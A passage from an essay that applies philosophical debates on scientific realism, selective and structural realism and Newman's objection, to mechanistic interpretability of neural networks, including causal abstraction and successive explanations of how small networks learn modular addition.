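There is a similar idea in Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*. They borrow from the physicist David Deutsch the thought that a good explanation is hard to vary, and define this with a score:

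hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E).

Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the data researchers fitted it to, and k(E) measures E's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. Deleting a claim that adds nothing to Acc(E) lowers k(E) and raises the score, so an explanation that contains such a claim isn't hard to vary. But the claim about neuron 812 might survive this test, because it helps to fit the activity that led the team to choose the neuron. Psillos's test is stricter because it doesn't count that kind of fit.

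### The charge of hindsight

The most influential objection to selective realism is that it works only in hindsight. Once we know which parts of a theory survived, we can easily claim that those parts produced its success. *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (Stanford 2003) argues that realists need criteria they can apply while a theory is still current. Without them, we can't tell which parts of today's theories to believe, even if we are sure that some parts are true.

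Psillos replies that eminent scientists pick out the essential parts of their own theories all the time, and that those parts tend to survive. Stanford's examples suggest otherwise. In each, a leading scientist thought that a claim was indispensable when it wasn't. Antoine Lavoisier wrote that one could hardly think about heat without admitting a special fluid. The biologist August Weismann argued that different cells must receive different hereditary material to develop differently. Biologists now think that nearly all of a body's cells carry the same genes. James Clerk Maxwell made a similar mistake about the ether.

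The evidence about caloric is mixed, since Psillos can point to Joseph Black, who didn't commit himself to the fluid. Cañas suggests settling the dispute by comparing the quality of the rival readings of Black and Lavoisier.

Lyons has a better reply. Psillos's three conditions don't depend on what scientists later came to believe, so people can apply them without hindsight, as long as "available" means available at the time. The conditions also test whether a particular prediction follows without a particular claim, which other people can check, rather than whether a scientist finds the claim indispensable. Lyons complains that Psillos never applies these conditions in his own case studies. With the ether, for example, Psillos seems to treat the survival of a claim as evidence that it was essential, which is what Stanford objects to.

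The speed of sound supports Lyons's reply. In 1823 Siméon Denis Poisson calculated it from a measured value of γ, without committing himself to any theory of heat. Laplace still believed in caloric, but Finn judges that the calculation he published that year was essentially independent of any such theory. In effect, both had removed caloric from the derivation before physicists gave it up. Even Lavoisier, who was wrong about what heat phenomena in general required, was right about a narrower question. In the 1780s he and Laplace pointed out that their measurements of specific heat didn't depend on what heat was.

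One case can't settle the matter, and other philosophers have tried to state a general method. Vickers, in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, considers a "recipe" for identifying at least some working and idle posits in advance. Identifying some idle posits might be enough to answer Laudan, because a realist who can show that a theory's abandoned parts were idle doesn't need a complete list of the working ones. However, Tulodziecki (2016), in *Against Selective Realism(s)*, argues that even these updated versions of selective realism fail for the zymotic theory of disease, another successful nineteenth-century theory. And Psillos's third condition covers only rivals that someone has thought of, so it doesn't address Stanford's separate worry about unconceived alternatives.

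### Naming the working claims in advance

Researchers who study networks are better placed than historians because they can write down what a prediction depends on before testing it. A useful record would include the predicted result, the claims it depends on, and what the explanation would predict if each claim were removed in turn.

For neuron 812, the first team might have written: "Giving neuron 812 the value it has on 'The letter in the drawer' will lower the probability of 'are' by at least 10 percentage points. Without the neuron claim, we have no reason to expect this drop." A single interchange intervention would then have given them evidence against the claim. They should also have said in advance whether they expected other neurons to compensate, so that they couldn't use compensation to excuse a failed prediction.

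A team could list a claim that the prediction doesn't need, either by mistake or to give the claim credit it hasn't earned. Before the test, it would help to have someone outside the team try to derive the prediction without each claim in turn. If they succeed, that claim comes off the list.

When a prediction depends on several claims, a failure doesn't show which of them is false. If replacing the direction's value had left the verb unchanged, either the structure claim or the direction claim could have been false. The other two predictions help identify which, because the one about "drawers" depends only on the structure claim and the one about new nouns depends only on the direction claim.

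Records like these would also let researchers test selective realism itself. When a later explanation replaces an earlier one, they could count how many of the claims recorded as working it keeps, and how many of the idle ones. If idle claims last as well as working ones, a claim's role in past successes is a poor guide to whether it will last. If an explanation has no such record, researchers have to reconstruct the dependencies from the published experiments, ideally before looking at what the next explanation kept.

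## Structural realism: believing the relations between the parts

Structural realists expect only an explanation's claims about relations to last. Selective realists don't say in advance which kinds of claim will last, because any claim that a prediction depended on can count as working. If structural realists are right about neural networks, researchers can believe in the causal structure an explanation describes while staying neutral about its attention heads and neurons.

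### From Fresnel to Maxwell

The main historical argument for structural realism is about light. In the 1820s Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. He thought that light was a vibration in an elastic ether. Suppose a ray meets the glass at an angle *i* to the perpendicular and continues inside it at an angle *r*. Ignoring signs, the amplitude of the reflected wave, as a fraction of the incoming one, is

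sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*)

for vibrations at right angles to the plane that contains the rays, and

tan(*i* − *r*) / tan(*i* + *r*)

for vibrations within that plane. The intensity is the square of the amplitude. For ordinary glass and an angle of 45°, *r* is about 28°, so the glass reflects about 9% of the first kind of light and less than 1% of the second.

In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell described light as oscillating electric and magnetic fields, and physicists later derived Fresnel's formulas from his theory. The formulas, which describe how reflected light depends on the angles and the direction of vibration, are still in use, but physicists replaced the account of what vibrates. For Fresnel the amplitude measured how far the ether moved, while in Maxwell's theory it measures the strength of a field. Physicists eventually gave up the ether.

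Henri Poincaré argued in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that Fresnel's theory had been right about these relations. John Worrall revived the argument in *Structural Realism* (1989) as a way to accept both the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction. On this view, Fresnel's theory succeeded because it had the structure right, and the loss of the ether is no reason to expect today's equations to be abandoned too. Worrall admitted that it is unusual for equations to survive unchanged, as Fresnel's did. More often the old equations survive only as a special case, approximately correct within some range, as Newton's are at speeds far below that of light.

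James Ladyman distinguished two versions of structural realism in *What Is Structural Realism?* (1998). On the epistemic version, things stand in these relations, but we can't know what those things are like in themselves. On the ontic version, which Ladyman prefers, structure is all there is, or at least more fundamental than things. One of his reasons is that quantum physics leaves it unclear whether particles are individuals.

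Neither version carries over easily to neural networks. According to the epistemic version, in physics we know the relations and not the things. In a network, researchers can see the parts but have to infer the steps, which is almost the reverse. The ontic version is hard to believe about neurons, which are plainly there. It is more plausible about features, because perhaps nothing makes a direction stand for "plural" except what causes it and what it causes. Either way, a structural realist about networks needs an argument that doesn't rely on hidden natures.

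### What the evidence can settle

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, reviewed writing on neural network representations and found no structural realism in it. Three of the five papers in the final sample fell under "structural idealism", the view that people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it. This is weak evidence about the field, because Culcu classified the papers alone and cut 27 candidates to five, partly for lack of time and partly to avoid papers that needed specialist knowledge. Also, none of the five reverse-engineers a particular network.

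Three months later, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explicitly defended a structuralist reading. They start from the problem of identifiability. Evidence about a network's representations usually picks out only an equivalence class, a set of descriptions that no available experiment can tell apart, so researchers learn only what those descriptions have in common. They conclude that identifiability is about which structure one can recover, not which entities exist. They compare the variables in any one description to coordinates, which can be Cartesian or polar for the same landscape.

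Their standard example is a representation that the evidence fixes up to permutation and rescaling. Suppose a network's activations carry two quantities, the subject's number *c*<sub>1</sub> and the verb's tense *c*<sub>2</sub>. A method recovers

*h* = PD*c*,

where D multiplies each quantity by a non-zero constant and P changes their order. If the constants are 2 and −3 and P swaps the order, then *h* = (−3*c*<sub>2</sub>, 2*c*<sub>1</sub>). One team might report *c* and another *h*. They disagree about which quantity comes first, about the units, and about whether past tense is positive or negative. They agree that there are two quantities, that each can change without the other, and about which sentences have the same value of each.

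Many methods don't get even this far. An autoencoder has an encoder *r* and a decoder *q*, and it is trained to make *q*(*r*(*x*)) close to *x*. For any invertible function *a*, the encoder *a*<sup>−1</sup>∘*r* and the decoder *q*∘*a* get exactly the same score, because *a* and its inverse cancel. The two coordinates could therefore just as well be *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub>, neither of which stands for number. A sparse autoencoder also has to use few features at a time, which excludes some of these alternatives, but several sparse solutions can still score about equally well. More varied data can help, but a method that relies on natural variation can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data.

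This supports structural realism less than it appears to. When only order and scale are undetermined, both teams have found the same two features and have only listed and measured them differently, which a full realist could accept. The argument is stronger when the equivalence class includes mixtures such as *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>, because then the teams no longer agree on the individual features.

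The equivalence class also depends on which experiments are available. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and it takes a magnet to tell them apart. A new experiment can split the class, but it leaves intact whatever all the members had in common. A structural realist can therefore accept that future tools will reveal more, even though this might make structure seem relative to the researcher's tools.

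### Making "structure" precise

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an exact account of what it is for a network to have the structure of an algorithm. The algorithm is a high-level model, with variables and rules for how each depends on others. It is a causal abstraction of the network, under a given alignment map between them, if interventions on the network have the effects that the matching interventions on the algorithm would have.

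One of their examples is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds in the second. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. B<sub>1</sub> records whether the objects in the first pair match, B<sub>2</sub> does the same for the second pair, and the answer is "yes" if B<sub>1</sub> = B<sub>2</sub>.

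Here is a simplified version of a network they use. The inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>4</sub> are each 0 or 1, and there are four hidden neurons:

- *h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) and *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>)
- *h*<sub>3</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>4</sub>) and *h*<sub>4</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>4</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>)

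The network outputs "yes" if *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> = *h*<sub>3</sub> + *h*<sub>4</sub>. The proposed alignment map links B<sub>1</sub> to the first two neurons and B<sub>2</sub> to the other two.

The usual score for such a proposal is interchange-intervention accuracy. For *n* pairs of a base input *b* and a source input *s*,

IIA = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>k</sub> **1**[ N(*b*<sub>k</sub> ← *s*<sub>k</sub>) = A(*b*<sub>k</sub> ← *s*<sub>k</sub>) ].

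A(*b* ← *s*) is the algorithm's output on the base input when one of its variables is set to the value it has on the source input. N(*b* ← *s*) is the network's output when the experimenter makes the matching swap inside it. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

In the base input (0, 0, 1, 1), both pairs match and the answer is "yes". In the source input (0, 1, 1, 1), the first pair doesn't match. Giving B<sub>1</sub> its source value should therefore change the answer to "no". In the network, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> go from (0, 0) to (0, 1), the two sums become 1 and 0, and the answer changes to "no" as expected. The swap gives the expected answer for all 256 pairs of base and source inputs, so the accuracy is 100%. If a researcher had linked B<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>1</sub> alone, swapping *h*<sub>1</sub> in this example would change nothing, and the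 network would still answer "yes" instead of "no". This map is right for 168 of the 256 pairs, or about 66%.

In trained networks, separate sets of neurons seldom match an algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* therefore introduced *distributed alignment search*, which learns a change of coordinates φ. The experimenter applies φ to the base and source states, swaps some of the new coordinates, applies φ<sup>−1</sup>, and lets the network continue. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the two-pairs task, earlier work found no sets of whole neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but rotating a layer's coordinates was enough to reveal those variables.

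Causal abstraction gives a structural realist something definite to believe, namely that some alignment map makes the network match the algorithm, without having to specify the map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions need not show where each high-level variable sits in the lower-level model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the map between two models isn't unique, much as one network can have many valid circuits for one behaviour. A structural realist might welcome this freedom because it separates structure from implementation, but it also exposes the claim to an objection almost a century old.

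### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can learn only about the structure of the world from physics. The mathematician Max Newman replied the following year that, if this were literally true, we could learn almost nothing about the world from physics.

Someone who claims only that some relation with a given structure holds between hidden objects is claiming little more than how many objects there are. Mathematically, a relation is only a set of pairs, and one can choose the pairs to produce any structure for which there are enough objects. For example, the claim that three hidden objects stand in a relation that puts them in order is true of any three objects. If the objects are a coin, a spoon and a key, one can define a relation that holds from the coin to the spoon, from the spoon to the key, from the coin to the key, and for no other pairs.

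Newman's objection does not apply to a theory's predictions about things we can observe. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman (1985) gave the objection its best-known modern form. They argued that if a theory claims only that the unobservable world has some relations with the right structure, it adds nothing to its observable predictions except a claim about how many things there are.

### When any algorithm fits

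Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a comparable result about networks. If researchers may use any alignment map they like, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different internal states.
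3. At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

In the proof, the map does the algorithm's computation. Because no information is lost, each internal state identifies the input that produced it. When an experimenter swaps coordinates between two inputs, the result is usually a combination that no input would produce naturally. The map can translate that combination back into any unused internal state, so it is defined to use one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough unused states, because the inputs are countable and the possible states are not.

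The theorem is closely analogous to Newman's argument. Condition 5 requires the right observable behaviour and condition 4 requires enough parts. Once both are met, almost nothing more is needed to guarantee the internal structure. Geiger and colleagues instead compare the theorem to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that nearly any physical object runs nearly any program if we may pair its states with the program's steps however we like. The theorem goes further than either comparison suggests, because the maps must also predict the effects of real interventions.

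Méloux and colleagues cite the theorem as a result about random networks, but condition 5 excludes networks that can't do the task. The evidence about such networks comes from experiments. In one, Sutter and colleagues used the two-pairs task and a small network with random weights. Their most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, while guessing would give about 50%.

Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which had to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched untrained, randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer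 map the algorithm matched it almost perfectly throughout training.

As with the random BERT, the untrained models had no learned mechanism to explain. The problem extends to claims about representation, because Geiger and colleagues think that an intermediate state gets its meaning largely from its causal role. On their view, a state represents "the second pair match" by playing the part of B<sub>2</sub>. If any structure can be attributed to any network, so can any of these meanings.

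### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply is to allow only some maps, most commonly linear ones. Linear maps can rotate or stretch the space of activations, but they can't look up which input produced a state. In the Pythia experiment, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. This is much closer to what we would expect if the maps were measuring something the model had learned.

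However, linear maps can also indicate structure that isn't there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start *Parasite Features* with a thought experiment. Suppose a quantity *n* in an English language model controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". Add a neuron *g* that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but has no outgoing connections, so the subject's gender can't affect the verb. Let *n* = −1 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". Then *g* is −1 for the first and +1 for the second.

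A linear map can have *g* and *n* − *g* as its two coordinates. An experimenter runs the sentence about the man, swaps in the woman's value of the first coordinate, and holds the second at 0. Since *g* is now 1, *n* also has to become 1, and the model continues with "are". The map has tied an idle neuron to a working one, which makes it look as though gender controls the number of the verb.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found the same effect in real models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly. A plausible hypothesis is that this model has a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't make this swap work, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions could. When the team removed those two dimensions, accuracy at addition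 fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is good evidence that the swap worked without finding the model's own way of carrying. It isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal, and the model might store the carry in some non-linear form.

A stricter rule would require every variable to have its own neurons. This would exclude the trick with *g* and *n*, but also the rotated variables that researchers found in the network trained on the two-pairs task.

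One could instead prefer simple maps without insisting on a fixed type. Sutter and colleagues found that maps with one or two layers fitted the largest Pythia model perfectly, but only later in training. So it may be informative to measure how much simpler the map can be for a trained network than for a random one. But they know of no principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Simplicity also depends on the starting coordinates, so measuring it from the neurons already gives them a special status.

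The restriction I find least arbitrary concerns new inputs.

A map that only memorises its training examples should fail on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on names that hadn't appeared in the maps' training, accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues consider this kind of test the most important. They accept that even a contrived map shows a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but they think the algorithm explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do in new cases. For instance, if a child really compares two relations, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces in the second pair.

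### Requiring real causal relations

Philosophers often answer Newman by saying that structural claims are about real relations, such as causal ones, and not about arbitrary sets of pairs. The coin and the spoon can be paired, for example, but one doesn't cause the other. This reply isn't enough on its own for networks, because interchange interventions already have real effects. Both the flexible maps and the map that tied *g* to *n* passed a causal test.

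The reply needs a requirement that the network itself uses the relation when nobody is intervening. Another circuit that Geiger and colleagues describe shows why. It computes whether the first pair match (D<sub>1</sub>), and separately computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step (D<sub>2</sub>). It never compares the second pair on their own. But D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> together determine whether the second pair match, so a map can define B<sub>2</sub> as "D<sub>1</sub> equals D<sub>2</sub>" and recover the whole two-step algorithm. To set B<sub>1</sub> to "match", an experimenter has to hold D<sub>1</sub> at that value and also rewire D<sub>2</sub> to depend only on the second pair. Most people would say this circuit doesn't follow the two-step algorithm, and the need for rewiring is a good reason to agree.

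To show that a network uses a relation, though, researchers have to point to the part that carries it. That raises the worry that structural realists can answer Newman only by bringing back the implementation claims they wanted to avoid. The restrictions differ in how much they bring back:

| Restriction | What it helps to exclude | What it assumes about implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable has its own neurons | Mixtures of unrelated directions | Particular neurons hold each variable |
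| The map is linear | Maps that look up the input | Variables occupy directions or groups of directions |
| The map works on new inputs | Maps that memorise examples | Nothing about particular parts |
| Removing the variable harms performance | Directions the network doesn't use | Some identifiable part does the job |

Only the requirement of separate neurons adds a full claim about implementation to the structural claim. Linearity is an assumption about the format of representations, and it can be true whichever neurons are involved. The removal test involves a particular part, but a researcher can use the result as evidence and still believe only that some part of the network does the job. This weaker belief would still hold if a later team found the variable in a different layer.

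So a structural realist about networks has to believe in a little more than structure. A reasonable claim might be that some part of the network holds B<sub>1</sub>, that a linear map can find it, and that the same map works on inputs that were not used to fit it. Researchers have to state these limits before they compare explanations. Otherwise, they can count any revision as preserving the structure. For example, researchers distinguish two algorithms for modular addition, Clock and Pizza, but a sufficiently flexible map might fit both to the same network.

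## Modular addition: what survived five successive explanations

The Clock and the Pizza are explanations of how small networks learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. The network receives two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, each from 0 to *n* − 1, and has to output (*a* + *b*) mod *n*, the remainder after dividing their sum by *n*. With *n* = 59 there are only 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can check all of them. Between January 2023 and December 2025, researchers published five explanations of such networks, and each after the first changed something in the earlier ones.

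### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for *n* = 113. It soon memorised these examples, but it began to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. (Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.) From the weights and activations, they concluded that the trained network was adding angles. For a frequency *f*, let *w* = 2π*f*/*n*. The algorithm is then:

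1. Place *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, by storing cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and do the same for *b*.
2. Find the cosine and sine of the sum's angle from the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. Give each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 if *c* is right and lower if it is wrong.
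4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and output the *c* with the highest total.

Step 4 is needed because one frequency separates neighbouring answers poorly. With *n* = 59, *f* = 1 and the sum 10 + 20, the right answer, 30, scores 1 and 31 scores 0.994, so a little noise could reverse their order. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44 instead, 30 gets a total of 3 and 31 gets about 0.69.

The trained network used five frequencies. Its performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed those five, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. They also replaced its scores with a weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reduced its error on pairs outside the training set. That result would be strange if the network used nothing like these waves.

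The weak point is step 2, which requires multiplication. Nanda and colleagues found the cosine and sine of the sum's angle in the MLP's output, but they didn't explain how the MLP could have produced them. Its neurons only add up their inputs and apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

### Averaging points

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the algorithm "Clock" and specified that attention does the multiplying. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from each token by a weight that depends on the input. The MLP should therefore receive a point already at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*).

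They then trained transformers with constant attention, which always mix the two numbers in equal proportions and so can't multiply them. These networks learned the task anyway. Zhong and colleagues proposed that they average the two points on the circle, which gives the midpoint

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · ( cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2) ).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. To find the sum, the network has to work out which two opposite slices of the disc contain the midpoint, hence the name "Pizza". The score for *c* becomes

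|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. For *n* = 59 and *f* = 1, the right answers score as follows:

| Inputs | Right answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 10, *b* = 20 | 30 | 1 | 0.86 |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 29 | 29 | 1 | 0.03 |

The numbers 0 and 29 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is almost at the centre, where all the slices meet. We can distinguish the two algorithms with inputs like these, but not with the pair (10, 20) alone, because a Clock whose scores were all 14% smaller would give the same result.

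Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent *a* and *b* as inputs) to a single circle. In a network with constant attention, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for some values of *a* − *b*. In a network with ordinary, trained attention, accuracy didn't depend on *a* − *b*. For each of three circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the circle's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

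With all three circles, the same network was right 91.4% of the time, because an input that is bad for one frequency is usually better for another. The network's frequencies were 3, 17 and 44. For the input (0, 29), the Pizza formula gives them scores of 0.08, 0.44 and 0.39 respectively.

A second test used gradients, which measure how much a slight change in an embedding affects a score. If only the average of the two embeddings matters, changing either one should have the same effect. The average similarity between the two gradients was 99% with constant attention and 33% with trained attention. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned different algorithms. When they varied the strength of attention, they found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock.

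If that's right, a small change in a network's design can change even the causal structure of its mechanism. But the comparison covers only networks whose embeddings form clean circles. Just 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met this condition, and some of the rest had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves.

### How a layer of neurons doubles an angle

The midpoint has the angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, which the network has to double to get *w*(*a* + *b*). Zhong and colleagues ran every input to check that the MLP does this, and gave one example of a circuit that could. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how a whole layer does it in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*.

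Each neuron has a phase φ, which shifts its wave along. Write *s* for the half-angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2. Leaving aside the factor that depends on *a* − *b*, a neuron outputs ReLU(cos(*s* + φ)), and its weight towards answer *c* is proportional to cos(*wc* + 2φ). If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles to estimate the area under a curve:

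∫<sub>−π</sub><sup>π</sup> ReLU(cos(*s* + φ)) · cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The ReLU distorts each wave, and adding the neurons' outputs with these weights leaves only the part with the doubled angle, without any neuron multiplying anything.

This explanation predicts that each neuron's outgoing phase is twice its incoming phase. This was almost exactly true in the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, where the sum over neurons differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. They also trained networks from other random starting points, for a total of 151. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency coming in and going out, and 78 of those 100 clearly showed the doubled phase at every frequency.

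They also found something awkward for the Pizza. The network had constant attention, but the Clock formula fitted its total scores better (R² = 0.98) than the Pizza formula did (0.86). The reason is that most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to

−cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

For (0, 29), −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) is almost exactly 1, so the extra term raises the right answer's score where the Pizza is weakest. For (10, 20), the cosine term is about −0.48, which lowers the score a little. The two pairs end up with more similar scores, as they would in a Clock. Yip and colleagues had found a network with Clock-like scores that couldn't have been using the Clock, because its attention was constant. This weakens any inference from a network's total scores to its mechanism.

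### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

By 2025, there seemed to be two algorithms for modular addition. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of a more abstract algorithm.

They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives a way to find a number from its remainders. Suppose *c* is between 0 and 90 and has remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means *c* is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second means it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so *c* is 10.

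This can't work directly for *n* = 59, which is prime and so has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues replace the exact lists with approximate ones. A neuron with frequency 17 responds similarly to numbers that are 7 apart, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 more than a multiple of 59. If it responds most to 30, it responds almost as much to 23 and 37, but not to 31. A neuron with frequency 3 responds similarly to numbers that are 20 apart. Within two such steps of 30, the first neuron's list is 16, 23, 30, 37 and 44, and the second neuron's is 49, 10, 30, 50 and 11. Again, only one number, 30, is on both lists.

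In their model, the input to a neuron in the first layer (before the ReLU) is

cos(*w*(*a* − *s*<sub>A</sub>)) + cos(*w*(*b* − *s*<sub>B</sub>)),

and its weight towards answer *c* is proportional to cos(*w*(*c* − *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)). The shifts *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> differ from neuron to neuron. If they are equal within each neuron, the outgoing shift is twice the incoming one, which is the pattern that Yip and colleagues had found.

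The "abstract algorithm" is specific enough to test because it predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of *n*. For *n* = 59, McCracken and colleagues' theorem implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every wrong one. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly logarithmically, with one clear exception. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embeddings learn every available frequency (29 for *n* = 59), and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

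They also replaced the inputs to first-layer neurons with fitted waves and found that the networks usually kept their full accuracy. This worked for plain MLPs and for transformers with constant or trained attention. In deeper transformers, later layers also needed terms in *a* + *b*.

I think these results are compatible with those of Nanda and colleagues, although they described neurons using products of waves, not just sums. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, while McCracken and colleagues fitted their inputs. The ReLU creates products from sums, so both descriptions can be right.

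### Discs and tori

The same group soon went further, arguing in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur naturally in trained networks.

Their argument starts from a theorem about phases. Take all the first-layer neurons with one frequency, and suppose that the input to neuron *i* is

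cos(*wa* + φ<sub>i</sub>) + cos(*wb* + ψ<sub>i</sub>).

Since cos(*x* + φ) = cos *x* cos φ − sin *x* sin φ, this is a weighted sum of four quantities: cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). There are two cases:

- If φ<sub>i</sub> = ψ<sub>i</sub> for every neuron, the four quantities matter only through cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*) and sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*). The possible states of the group form a flat disc, which is the Pizza.
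- If the two phases vary separately, all four quantities matter. The states form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one angle for *a* and another for *b*.

They do not form the Clock's circle in either case. All pairs with the same sum share one point on that circle, and forming it would require neurons whose inputs already contain products.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had published and classified as a Clock. Two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the inputs to one group of neurons. That alone would fit either account, since a circle and a disc both span two dimensions, but the points filled a disc, which is the Pizza's shape.

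To see whether this was typical, the team trained 703 networks with one hidden layer for each of four designs. (The appendix gives this figure for each design, although the main text can be read as giving 703 in total.) Two of the designs were transformers with constant and with trained attention. The third added the two embeddings and passed the result to an MLP, and the fourth put them side by side. For each neuron, the team recorded the pair (*a*, *b*) that activated it most, and also the centre of mass of its activity. If a neuron's two phases are equal, its peak should lie near the line *a* = *b*. They compared the designs with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions:

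| Designs compared | Distance between peaks | Distance between centres of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and trained attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Added embeddings and trained attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Trained attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.289 | 0.261 |

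The supposed Pizza and Clock designs are the closest pair, though the difference between them is statistically significant. A figure caption in the same paper gives slightly smaller distances for this pair, 0.024 and 0.018. In a separate test on 100 networks of each kind, the team counted the holes in the shapes formed by the neurons' inputs. The first layer contained mostly discs in every design except the side-by-side one, where it contained tori. Circles appeared in later layers and at the output.

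The result for trained attention matters more because a network with trained attention could have learned something other than the Pizza. Constant attention adds the two embeddings in equal proportions, and adding points on a circle gives a disc, so that design nearly guarantees the Pizza.

### How strong is the case against the Clock?

The theorem rules out the Clock only under the assumption that the inputs to neurons are sums of separate waves in *a* and *b*. The measurements of peaks rely on the same assumption, which comes from the group's earlier work. Still, the peaks are some evidence against the Clock, because a Clock neuron would be equally active for every pair with the same sum, so there would be no reason to expect its peak near *a* = *b*.

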